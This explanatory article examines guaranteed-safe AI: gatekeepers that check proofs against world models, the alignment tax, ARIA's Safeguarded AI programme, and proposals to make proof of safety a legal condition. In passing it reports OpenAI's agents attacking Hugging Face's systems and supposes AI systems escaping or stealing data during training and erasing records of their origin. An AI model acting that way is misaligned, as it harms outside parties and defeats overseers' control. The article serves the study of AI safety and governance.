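# Guaranteed-safe AI: what it costs to compete and what coordination it needs

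## What verified-only AI is and where its costs arise

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of AI designs in which a system's outputs take effect only after they pass a check against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of acceptable effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argued that testing alone cannot show an advanced system to be safe, because it does not show what the system does on untested inputs. They also argued that systems with guarantees could be built "while remaining competitive with AI systems without such guarantees".

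That second claim matters most under a verified-only regime, which is a rule, adopted by a firm, a state or a group of states, that advanced AI may act only through outputs that pass formal checking. Unrestricted AI is any AI whose outputs people may use without a formal guarantee, however much testing it has had. Whoever adopts the rule gives up some of the value that unrestricted AI would have brought them. The regime's economic competitiveness is the value they keep, as a fraction of the value of unrestricted AI.

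The best-funded attempt to build the machinery is probably British. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research. Its central idea is a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI's proposed action through only if a proof of compliance checks. (Dalrymple often uses the word for the whole workflow around that component as well.)

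### World model, specification and verifier

The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its surroundings. For an electricity grid, it would contain the equations that link generation, demand and the flow on each line. Without such a model, a proof can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs, but most of what people mean by safety concerns the effects of those outputs. The safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. For the grid, it might require that all lines stay within their limits with at least a given probability. The verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. If this guarantee is a machine-checked proof that the system meets a written specification under stated assumptions, it is formal verification in the ordinary sense.

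Dalrymple and colleagues add two conditions. The specification should encode risk limits that society has chosen, ideally by collective deliberation, and the world model should include every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. They allow verifiers a wide range of rigour, on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). In their view, only levels 8 and above give strong guarantees. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero.

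Even a bound of zero holds only inside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, our confidence that a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in the real world should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, that is about 90 per cent over a thousand steps and 99.9 per cent over ten. This is one reason designers prefer to verify short stretches of operation and renew the guarantee often.

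A guarantee can apply to a network's outputs or to the network itself, and the two require different work. With a guarantee on outputs, the network may stay as opaque as any current language model. People know that whatever the gatekeeper passes complies, but not why the network proposed it or what the network would do without the gatekeeper. Every action also needs a new proof. A guarantee on the network covers everything it might do across a range of situations, so single actions don't need their own proofs. But checking every possible case in advance can require computation that grows exponentially, as Dalrymple concedes. His plan therefore includes retraining or compressing powerful models into networks that are easier to verify, as well as verifiers fast enough to run alongside the controller.

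### One order to the grid

Dalrymple lists real-time power dispatch, the minute-by-minute instructions that keep electricity supply equal to demand, as one application. Suppose an AI proposes to discharge a battery for five minutes and turn down a gas plant. This would raise the expected flow on one transmission line to 92 megawatts, below the line's limit of 100. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the designs of Dalrymple and his colleagues.

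Engineers had to write the model and the specification long before the proposal, and they cannot do this for every task. A grid is a favourable case. Dalrymple's criteria for an early application ask for a solid scientific consensus, phenomena that people can measure, behaviour that does not depend heavily on small differences in starting conditions, and an existing controller to compare against. Much of what people would like AI to do does not meet these criteria. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on diverse facts about the world and the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm even when they know all the facts. A verified system cannot take on a task that nobody can specify, however capable its AI is. The system's coverage is the share of valuable tasks for which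 someone can write a usable model and specification.

Verification can cover more than this example suggests, for two reasons that Dalrymple and colleagues give. First, engineers can sometimes specify the behaviour of a whole system when they cannot specify its parts. For example, "the car does not collide" is a workable requirement even though nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian. Second, the model can allow people any behaviour within a set instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier must then show that the system stays safe for every behaviour in the set.

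The second device reduces how much of the line's capacity the AI can use. In the dispatch example, the model does not predict the evening's demand exactly, so it allows for a flow up to 12 megawatts above the expected level. The flow under the proposed order could then reach 104 megawatts, so the gatekeeper must reject the order, although the true flow would very likely have stayed below 95. To pass, the AI has to hold the expected flow at 88. The 12-megawatt margin therefore leaves four megawatts of useful capacity unused on this line in this interval. A more accurate model would recover some of that capacity, but it would require more engineering and usually a harder proof.

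The revised order then needs a proof, and one common form of evidence is a barrier certificate. In the simplest case, this is a function of the grid's state that is negative for every state the grid might now be in, positive for every overloaded state, and never increasing as the grid evolves. If such a function exists, the grid cannot reach overload, because the function's value would have to rise from negative to positive. Finding the function can be very hard, but checking it is comparatively easy. The same is true of certificates in general, which are mathematical objects, such as proofs or bounds, that a small trusted program can check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026), builds on this difference by using AI to search for certificates while keeping the checker small.

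Searching for a certificate still takes time. If the AI needs six minutes to find one for a grid order that covers the next five, the order expires before it can be used. Search also takes labour. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that verifying even fairly simple properties of software required highly specialised human work, and they looked to AI to take over most of it.

Checking a proof is the easy step. A few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a proof checker. People need to understand that code and the specification, but not the proof or the AI that found it. Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so experts spend some of the hours they save on proofs auditing those specifications and assumptions.

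If the certificate passes the check, the gatekeeper releases the order. If it fails or arrives late, a backup controller takes over, because the grid cannot go without one. Dalrymple wants this backup to have stronger guarantees across a wider variety of situations, and accepts that it will do the task less well. A monitor also compares incoming measurements with the model during operation and switches to the backup when the two diverge. With the backup available, a well-designed main controller can operate with a weaker proof, which only has to establish that the backup could still bring the grid to safety after the next step or two. But dispatch is worse while the backup is running, and the operator has paid to build and verify two controllers where a rival built one.

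The rival has probably also been running for some time, because the verified system cannot issue its first order until its model, specification, verifier and backup all exist. The verified system therefore reaches the market later even if nothing goes wrong.

### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean the total capability, speed, money or time given up to make a system safe, compared with the best system built without that aim. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the spread of the term to Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on making AI follow human intentions. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, whose title refers only to time.

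Christiano's slides *Scalable AI control* (2017) framed the problem as taking whatever "benchmark AI" works and finding an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and remains so as the ingredients of AI improve. If no such counterpart exists, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. Remaining efficient as the ingredients improve is hard for verified systems, because a gatekeeper that adds little overhead to this year's model may add a great deal to a later one that performs longer and stranger tasks.

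markovial and Dakara, in *Alignment Tax*, mark out the extremes. At zero tax nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system; at the maximum tax the aligned system does nothing useful, and the choice is between unaligned AI and none. They also report the two responses that Christiano distinguishes. Companies and governments can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

The kinds of cost that guaranteed-safe AI incurs matter more than the total. Jan Leike distinguishes three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before deployment. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had made nearly the same distinction and added that which one matters depends on the kind of race. If AI improves explosively within one project, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price but arrives 100 days later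 still loses. In an economy that changes over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but a small, permanent difference in running cost might.

Some of the costs in the grid example arise once and others recur. Dalrymple and colleagues see the one-time costs as an advantage of their approach, because thorough testing has to start again for each new AI system, whereas a good specification and a scalable verification method can serve many systems at little extra cost for each. This argument is sound for the verifier but weaker for the world model, which has to be updated as households install solar panels and operators add batteries. Dalrymple himself lists keeping network models current among the jobs a grid would want AI to do. The costs of proof search and excess caution recur with every order.

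Part of the one-off cost has meanwhile shifted to developers of general-purpose models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how the agency abandoned its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected the leading general-purpose models to supply many of the needed capabilities soon anyway. According to Ammann, the agency redirected £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. This makes verification cheaper, but its cost now depends on progress in the unrestricted AI that verified-only AI has to compete with.

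Lost quality and lost coverage also need separate treatment. Leike proposes measuring a performance tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs to catch up. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. This measure works for the dispatch order, where more computation might find a better order that passes verification. It has no meaning for the chatbot's advice, because if nobody can write the specification, no amount of computation will let a verified-only system do the task.

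### A formula for relative value

A simple formula, this reference's own, keeps these quantities apart:

relative value = f·g + a − c

Here f is coverage, with each task weighted by its value, and g is the verified system's performance on covered tasks as a fraction of unrestricted AI's performance. The term a is the value of tasks open only to verified systems, as when a grid operator refuses any controller that lacks a guarantee, and c is the added cost. Both a and c are measured as fractions of the total value of unrestricted AI, which is set to 1.

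With illustrative values of f = 0.20, g = 0.9, a = 0.05 and c = 0.03, the covered tasks contribute 0.18. The tasks reserved for verified systems add 0.05 and costs subtract 0.03, so the regime keeps 0.20, or a fifth of the value.

Removing the whole performance penalty, so that g rises to 1, would raise relative value by 0.02. Doubling coverage to 0.40 while leaving performance unchanged would raise it by 0.18, nine times as much. Some advocates claim that verified code need not lose any performance, but even if they are entirely right, the regime would keep only 0.22 of the value at 0.20 coverage.

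In the grid example, excess caution, missed deadlines and time on the backup controller all lower g, while engineering labour and the computation spent on proofs go into c. Delay has no separate term because the formula describes a single date, and a verified system's f is zero before its release.

The calculation also somewhat overstates the gain from expanding coverage, since engineers will specify the easy tasks first. If verified systems reach only half of unrestricted performance on the second fifth of tasks, and the added cost doubles to 0.06, doubling coverage gains 0.07 instead of 0.18. That is still more than three times the gain from perfect performance on the original tasks.

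## The case that verified AI can compete on its merits

Firms would adopt verified AI without any law or treaty if it performed as well as unrestricted AI and also won work that buyers refuse to give to unverified systems. The main arguments that it could do both come from people who also wanted coordination. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes obliging every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to block code that lacks a proof of compliance. Dalrymple hoped that rival powers would agree to use only verified AI. But their arguments about performance and demand don't depend on those policies.

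### Learning an algorithm and running it

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of the group Beneficial AI Research, start their argument with how neural networks learn. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Because the output changes smoothly with each weight, developers can use calculus to find small adjustments that reduce the error at each step. They cannot search through ordinary programs this way, because changing one character usually breaks a program. The number of possible programs also grows exponentially with their length.

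This advantage applies only during training. As Tegmark and Omohundro put it, "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." A trained network is one of many ways to run a calculation in parallel, and conventional software can be similarly efficient. Engineers who replaced a network with verified software that did the same job should therefore expect no "performance hit". The software might even be more efficient, because older methods still beat networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating a function of a few variables between known points.

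Suppose a neural network has learned to sort lists from examples. Someone who works out the rule it learned can write that rule in a dozen lines of code, prove that the output is always an ordered rearrangement of the input, and discard the network. This program will almost certainly run faster than the network did.

Unlike sorting, many of the skills that people pay for may have no short algorithm. In a trivial sense, every trained network is already a program, made of a few loops of multiplication and addition plus perhaps a hundred billion constants. An engineer could translate that program into another language without losing performance, but the translation would be as hard to verify as the original, because the constants determine whether it behaves well. The point about execution does not show that engineers can rewrite a network's skill in a form that is both equally good and open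 to proof, so the argument needs that as a further premise.

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that language models look far too messy inside to verify easily. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations a trained network performs, will make verification possible. By 2023 researchers had found recurring circuits in language models and could sometimes divide a model into modules. Tegmark and Omohundro expect much faster progress once powerful AI does this research. A large store of facts need not prevent verification either, since a verified program can consult a database without proving every entry, as long as safety does not depend on the entries being true.

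They also consider having a model write out its own skill as code, much as physicists have turned their sense of how objects fall into equations. They worry that this may require artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and some researchers think waiting until then would be too late for safety. Conversion by either route also takes time, while a competitor can deploy the original network as soon as training ends.

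Even a perfect conversion would reproduce the network's harmful outputs along with the useful ones. Engineers must forbid some behaviour to make the code safe, and a specification strict enough to exclude the harm will often exclude useful outputs too. The "no performance hit" argument applies to converting the network into code, not to restricting what the code does. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specification with AI's help, starting with easy cases such as a requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Such restrictions exclude almost nothing useful, because no legitimate user wants the forbidden behaviour.

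A convincing test would take a network that people already pay to use, replace it with proven code and compare the two on quality and speed. Tegmark and Omohundro described such conversion as a goal and did not claim that anyone had done it. Their proposed benchmark starts with a much easier task, in which researchers would train a network on the inputs and outputs of a known algorithm, such as the sorting method quicksort, and then try to recover the algorithm from the network.

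AI has since become much better at the related task of proving properties of conventional software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, a DeepMind team and its AI agents verified the compiled encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Matching the program's instructions to a formal model of the processor took 5.3 million lines of proof.

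These results support the case on speed. A proof about compiled code need not slow the program down, because the processor runs that same code. But the designers of an encryption library know what it should do and have divided it into functions that a prover can treat separately. A language model has neither a specification nor that kind of structure, so the results are only weak evidence that anyone could convert one into verified code.

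Even if verified AI performed as well as other AI, it could still cost more. Tegmark and Omohundro think provable safety is worth "possibly large amounts of expense". They ask whether ensuring human survival would justify spending $1 trillion or $50 trillion, against annual world output of about $105 trillion. Survival may be a good reason for governments to pay, but it gives a firm little reason to expect an advantage over competitors that don't.

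### ARIA's two doubts and the planned tests

A gatekeeper can check the outputs of an opaque language model, so Dalrymple's programme at ARIA did not depend on turning the whole model into conventional code. In his original 2024 thesis, he named two doubts about competitiveness that he meant to refute by demonstration. The first was that training AI to provably satisfy a safety specification "wouldn't be economically competitive", even if someone could write the specification. The second was that nobody would use the result, because "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead".

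To answer the first doubt, Dalrymple planned to have a machine-learning team train a controller in simulation for a complex and important system, with a verifiable bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour. The controller had to perform better than uncertified ones and withstand adverse events better. The application teams would build the performance measures so that the controller's developers would not be assessing their own work.

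Dalrymple described ways a verifier could help a restricted controller outperform unrestricted ones by improving its training. If the verifier excludes unsafe actions from practice runs, the controller doesn't use up trials on them. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller fails, engineers can add that situation to the training data, whereas random simulation might not produce it for a long time.

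However, an uncertified competitor can use both techniques and then drop the proof requirement at deployment. The best reply is that this competitor would save little. It would already have paid for the model, the specification and the verifier, and would avoid only the burden of meeting the proof requirement in operation. Whether that burden is small depends on how much excess caution and how many missed deadlines the requirement causes, as in the grid example.

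The choice of competitor also affects what a victory would prove. Dalrymple's overall aim for the programme was to improve on "existing operations". Suppose, with invented figures, that a grid's current software wastes £100 million of fuel a year. A verified controller reduces the waste to £95 million, and an uncertified one that uses the latest AI reduces it to £90 million. The verified controller beats current practice but delivers only half the saving that unrestricted AI would. To show that verified AI is competitive in the sense used here, it would have to face the best uncertified system available at the time. (Across the whole economy Dalrymple asked for far less than parity, since his game-theoretic model required only that verified AI yield more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value.)

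Simulation could also make a certified controller look safer than it would be on a real grid. If engineers build the simulator from the same equations as the world model, the test never includes situations that the model leaves out.

The second doubt was that nobody would use verified systems. To answer it, Dalrymple wanted at least one organisation to keep such a system in production use, and expected to fund two to four teams, each in a different application area. This is a more demanding test than a trial, because someone has to maintain the model and renew the proofs as conditions change. Other buyers might not pay the full price for a system that one organisation had adopted with public money, but one lasting deployment would be enough to refute the claim that nobody would use them.

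### Trust as a commercial advantage

Dalrymple also argued that organisations would want verified AI for its reliability, which matters much more in business-critical and safety-critical work than in entertainment, media, advertising and sales. Organisations that do critical work hold back from AI they cannot rely on. If a guarantee overcomes their reluctance, verified AI can enter markets that remain closed to its unrestricted competitors. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, restated the argument in 2026, saying that AI society cannot trust leads to security incidents and leaves useful applications unadopted.

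The argument assumes that poor reliability is the reason these organisations don't use AI. They might instead lack data, have old equipment or worry about liability. Dalrymple's choice of applications addresses this, because he looked for areas where unreliability was already a serious barrier to automation. That makes the assumption more plausible, but only in those areas.

It also assumes that a formal guarantee would satisfy the buyer. A hospital that distrusts an AI system may distrust the mathematical model behind the guarantee just as much. Ammann accepts that a proof is useful only if other parties will act on it, and that they need good reason to believe it concerns the system they are buying. Certificates do have an advantage over a vendor's test results. A regulator can run the small checking program itself and have experts audit the model and specification, without trusting the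 AI that found the proof.

The most doubtful assumption is that no cheaper form of assurance is good enough. Unrestricted AI may become reliable enough for most buyers after ordinary testing, and a cautious firm can have a person approve each action. But testing is a poor substitute when failures are rare and very damaging. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure, under conditions that match real use. Dalrymple adds that users combine deployed models with other software in far more ways than any evaluation can cover.

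Verified AI is usually slower than unrestricted AI, but it can be faster when a person must approve the unrestricted system's actions. If an engineer needs ten minutes to approve an order to the grid and a verifier needs one, the verified system is faster. Ammann envisions verified AI doing work that now requires human oversight at every step, and doing it faster than a human team could alone. This advantage disappears if buyers become willing to let unrestricted AI act alone, and it shrinks if they want a person to approve the verified system's actions too.

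A single verified product can compete on trust even if it performs somewhat worse, because an unrestricted competitor earns nothing in a market closed to it. The requirement is much higher for a verified-only regime. With the illustrative values from the formula above (coverage of 0.20, performance of 0.9 and added cost of 0.03), the regime keeps 15 per cent of the total value of unrestricted AI before any trust premium. To match unrestricted AI, tasks open only to verified systems would have to add the other 85 per cent.

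Success in closed markets also gives a firm no reason to adopt a verified-only rule. It can sell a verified controller to grid operators and an unrestricted chatbot to everyone else, and it will usually earn more by selling both. So even if every premise of the trust argument is true, we should expect verified AI to be sold alongside unrestricted AI. Firms would voluntarily give up unrestricted AI only after competition had extended verified AI to most valuable work.

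### What became of the tests

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand before the controllers could be compared. It had paid a few teams to prepare proposals, then invited applications for a single £18 million grant by 1 October 2025. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalled thinking, as the deadline approached, that the agency would probably select nobody, because he expected general-purpose models to supply many of the skills anyway.

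The applications strand changed as well. ARIA dropped its planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems such as grids and supply chains, and made cybersecurity the main focus. The original aim had been to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat interface. ARIA had thought that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it concluded that events had disproved this. (Ammann also judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely.)

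None of this shows that verified AI failed to compete, because ARIA never ran the comparison and did not cite poor performance as a reason for stopping. But ARIA's explanation counts against the more optimistic case, in which verified systems become attractive early enough to displace unrestricted ones. Powerful general-purpose AI reached users while the verified alternative was still a research programme.

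Judging by the work at Anthropic and DeepMind, Dalrymple's expectation about proof skills has held up fairly well. But the cancelled strand also covered building world models, reasoning consistently with them, and training controllers that combine strong performance with a guarantee. Proofs about software libraries are weak evidence of progress on controllers. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times report on firms that use AI to verify software, Metz points out that someone must first write down how the program should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that happens once people use it.

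Faster progress in general-purpose AI also improves the unverified systems that verified AI competes with. Suppose a verified controller starts at 90 per cent of an unrestricted controller's performance. If better models then raise the verified controller's performance by 30 per cent and the unrestricted one's by 50 per cent, the verified controller falls to 78 per cent of its competitor's performance, even though it has improved. Advances that make proofs easier to produce help verified AI catch up only if they improve it more than they improve AI that needs no proof.

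ARIA has reported neither of the results that Dalrymple originally promised. As of October 2026, its programme page listed eight funded cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. As of November, ARIA was inviting proposals on its funding page for further security components with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would attack each component. Neither page reports a certified controller that outperformed uncertified ones, or an organisation that runs a gatekeeper-protected AI system in production.

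SAILS, a team continuing some of the earlier work on physical systems, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built models of their processes and begun to develop products with industrial partners. The interviews helped the team identify promising uses for verified AI, but they do not show that anyone will buy it.

The new cybersecurity projects could provide better evidence of demand, since ARIA will help the teams work towards real-world adoption. They will provide less evidence of how well AI performs under a gatekeeper. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between critical systems. AI may write the firewall and find its proof, but the finished product is conventional software that competes with other firewalls. Its success would show that organisations will use verified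 software written with AI's help, but not whether an AI system that must prove each action safe can keep up with one that doesn't have to. Ammann has left open whether to hold another funding round for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

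## The case for making proof of safety a legal condition

Firms that can sell both verified and unrestricted AI have little reason to stop selling the unrestricted kind, so someone would probably have to impose a rule allowing only verified AI. The main argument for making that rule a law is that unsafe AI creates an externality, meaning harm to people outside the sale. A developer pays for the whole proof, while most of the people it protects are neither customers nor shareholders. Competitors who skip the proof can charge less or release sooner. Each developer may therefore decline to pay for a proof, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did.

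Suppose, with invented figures, that a proof costs £10 million and reduces the expected harm from an AI system by £50 million, of which the developer would have borne £2 million. Society gains £40 million from the proof, but the developer loses £8 million, plus any sales that go to cheaper competitors. A law requiring proof from every developer prevents those lost sales and lets developers pass much of the cost on to customers, because no competitor can undercut them by skipping the proof.

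The share of harm that falls on outsiders depends on the product. A grid operator suffers much of the damage when its own controller fails, so it has good reason to demand proof in the contract, and a legal requirement adds little. The case for a legal requirement is much stronger when the victims are outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

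OpenAI's response to that attack gives some idea of how much money and time precautions take. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's monitoring system added an estimated 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Tighter security in research environments also caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. None of these measures was formal verification, which would have cost more.

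There is also some evidence that competitors benefit when a developer withholds a model over safety concerns. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason, the blogger thezvi observed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that this left Anthropic in a strong position. He hoped Anthropic would use its lead to hold back models of its own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards, which would reduce this advantage if every developer had to meet them.

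Companies do take some safety measures without a legal duty, so voluntary safety does not necessarily unravel. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes company policies that set conditions for halting development or deployment. OpenAI did pause training and cancel a release. But companies choose the conditions themselves and can rewrite them, and OpenAI's most expensive measures came after an accident. The evidence suggests developers will supply less safety than the public would want, and almost certainly less formal proof.

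That justifies some intervention, but not necessarily a requirement for proof. In the example above, a developer who had to compensate everyone for the full £50 million of expected harm would buy the £10 million proof voluntarily.

### Why liability may not be enough

Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose the £50 million of expected harm is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £50 billion disaster. A developer worth £5 billion can pay at most a tenth of the damage. Its expected liability is therefore £5 million, half the price of the proof, so it would rationally take the risk.

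Victims also have to find out whom to sue. Omohundro argued in *Regulating AGI* (2025) that artificial general intelligence would make this impractical. People had already downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can modify such a model on a consumer graphics card and use it anonymously. A system skilled at hacking could also erase records of where it came from. He rejects human approval as a substitute, arguing that people think too slowly to control such systems and would become targets for bribery, blackmail and manipulation.

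Omohundro would rely instead on provable contracts, which are rules written in a formal language and enforced by a gatekeeper on secure machines. These contracts would prevent harm, whereas liability only compensates for it afterwards.

However, someone who runs a modified model anonymously has no more reason to accept a provable contract than to obey a court. Omohundro's discussion of tracing AI systems suggests an answer. Models do harm mostly through their actions, so drone makers, cloud providers and messaging services could refuse to act for a model that lacks the right credentials. They could demand proofs in the same way. But then the legal duty would have to fall on the owners of that equipment as well as on AI developers, and many owners would have the same incentive to avoid the cost.

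Courts would still have to decide who pays when a badly written contract permits a harmful action. Omohundro accepts that provable contracts must be integrated with the legal system, and suggests that the law on smart contracts (programs that carry out agreed transactions automatically) could offer some guidance. His argument is a good reason to add prevention to liability where harm could be catastrophic or untraceable, but a much weaker reason to abolish liability for large, identifiable developers.

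### Proof, risk bounds and safety cases

A law requiring developers to show that AI is safe could demand very different kinds of evidence. Consider a company that makes DNA to order and uses an AI system to refuse dangerous requests without human review. Dalrymple and colleagues list this kind of screening among the possible uses of guaranteed-safe AI.

If the law required a machine-checked proof, the company would first have to define a dangerous sequence formally. It might specify that the system must refuse any order containing a stretch of 50 letters that matches an entry on a controlled list. A proof would then establish that no order could make the software break that rule, but not that every permitted sequence is harmless. Proving that would require a reliable mathematical model linking molecular structure to disease, and biologists don't have one that covers every possible sequence.

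A quantitative risk bound limits how often harm may occur. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. Suppose the company receives a million orders a year, of which 100 are dangerous, and the law allows one dangerous release per century on average. The system may miss at most one dangerous order in 10,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence through tests alone, the company would have to run about 30,000 dangerous sequences without a miss.

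A company that screens orders for toxins could reduce the testing it needs by using two screening systems. If the systems fail independently and each misses at most one dangerous order in 100, together they miss at most one in 10,000. About 300 tests of each system could support the one-in-100 figure. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this way of multiplying failure rates, which safety engineers already use. But if both systems learned from the same database of known toxins, a newly designed toxin could get past both, and the calculated limit on missed orders would be far too low.

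*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to the most advanced models, whose developers would have to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The DNA company might submit its test results, its checks on customers, its plan for updating the controlled list and the findings of experts who tried to fool the system, along with the proof about the 50-letter rule and the risk bound. A regulator would then have to judge whether this was enough.

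A requirement for proof gives the regulator little discretion once someone has fixed the specification. A safety case gives the regulator much more, which makes it usable for systems that nobody can fully specify but also makes it easier for the regulator to accept a weak argument. A risk bound lets the public choose how much danger to tolerate, if someone can estimate it honestly.

### Who must prove what

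Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal with the approval of new medicines. A drug company has to satisfy experts at a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a drug. They would make those who sell and deploy potentially harmful AI show that it meets standards set by society. They expect this to attract investment in AI safety, just as drug approval led companies to spend heavily on clinical trials. Hardware that does not run unproven code would enforce the requirement, so fines would not be needed.

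The comparison with drug approval supports placing the burden of showing safety on developers, but not demanding mathematical proof. Drug companies run trials on samples of patients, and regulators weigh the benefits against the side effects for a particular use. The result is closer to a risk bound in a safety case than to a proof. A general-purpose model also has no single use to judge it by, so the regulator would have to either assess an enormous range of uses or approve the model for only a few.

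*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the burden of proving safety on developers once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the system then stays off the market, whereas it could be sold if a regulator had to prove it dangerous. Russell and his co-authors would accept either a proof or a sound bound on the probability of failure. They suggest that society could decide how many accidents of each size to tolerate per year, but they don't say where the threshold should lie or what the penalty should be.

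Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, gives much more detail. His tiers depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, where strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks it does best:

- A system that is weak in all three faces no requirements.
- A system that is strong in one may need a safety case before deployment, depending on its use.
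- A system that is strong in two needs registration before training. Before deployment it needs independent audits and a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm below an authorised level.
- A system that is strong in all three needs official approval of a safety plan before training. Its safety case for deployment must also cover matters such as cybersecurity, human control and a shutdown mechanism that nobody can remove.
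- Any system that uses more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second when running, is prohibited until an international agreement raises the limit.

The DNA screening system is narrow, but it matches experts and acts alone, so it would probably count as strong in two. Aguirre would therefore require a risk bound for it and no machine-checked proof. (He adds that especially risky uses may deserve a higher tier, and gives an expert virology system as his example.)

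He is less consistent about the most capable permitted systems. In the main text, the top tier of licences requires quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development. In his detailed table, developers need only an approved plan before training, and must guarantee bounded risk before deployment. This matters because a dangerous system might escape or steal data during training.

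Formal proof has a smaller place in Aguirre's legal scheme. Developers of systems that combine all three strengths would face strict liability, which means they would pay for harm even if they were not at fault. They could avoid this by showing either that the system is "provably safe" or, through a risk analysis, that its expected harm is negligible. Aguirre also mentions provable safety as a possible standard for raising the limit on computation. He recommends a large public programme to develop formal verification, which suggests that he does not think developers could meet a general proof requirement yet.

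| Proposal | Who carries the burden | What they must show | Who decides | Where it applies | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Sellers and deployers; hardware makers enforce | Proof of compliance with public standards | A proof checker in the hardware | Potentially harmful AI on powerful hardware | The code does not run |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Developers | A proof or a quantitative bound | Regulators, with public scrutiny of assumptions | Above an unspecified level of risk or capability | Not specified |
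| Aguirre | Developers | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm | National authorities | Systems strong in at least two of his properties | No licence to deploy; court orders and strict liability for the most dangerous systems |
| Omohundro | The AI's operator, through a proof for each action | Compliance with a provable contract | Proof-checking software | Any action the contract governs | The action does not happen |

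### The law at the end of 2026

Existing law requires much less than any of these proposals. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates high-risk ones. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't have to supply a machine-checked proof. They face fines for violations of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Aguirre complains that the Act exempts military AI, would be hard to enforce against American companies and doesn't stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

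OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers duties under both the EU Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework describes a process for assessing and mitigating risk, informed by management standards such as ISO 42001. These standards govern how an organisation handles risk, and a company can follow them without proving anything about a model's behaviour.

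New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published safety protocols and incident reports. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Certifiers could have asked for formal proofs, but neither bill required them to. Illinois's SB 315 is very unlikely to require proof that frontier models are safe, because that would exclude every current one from the state.

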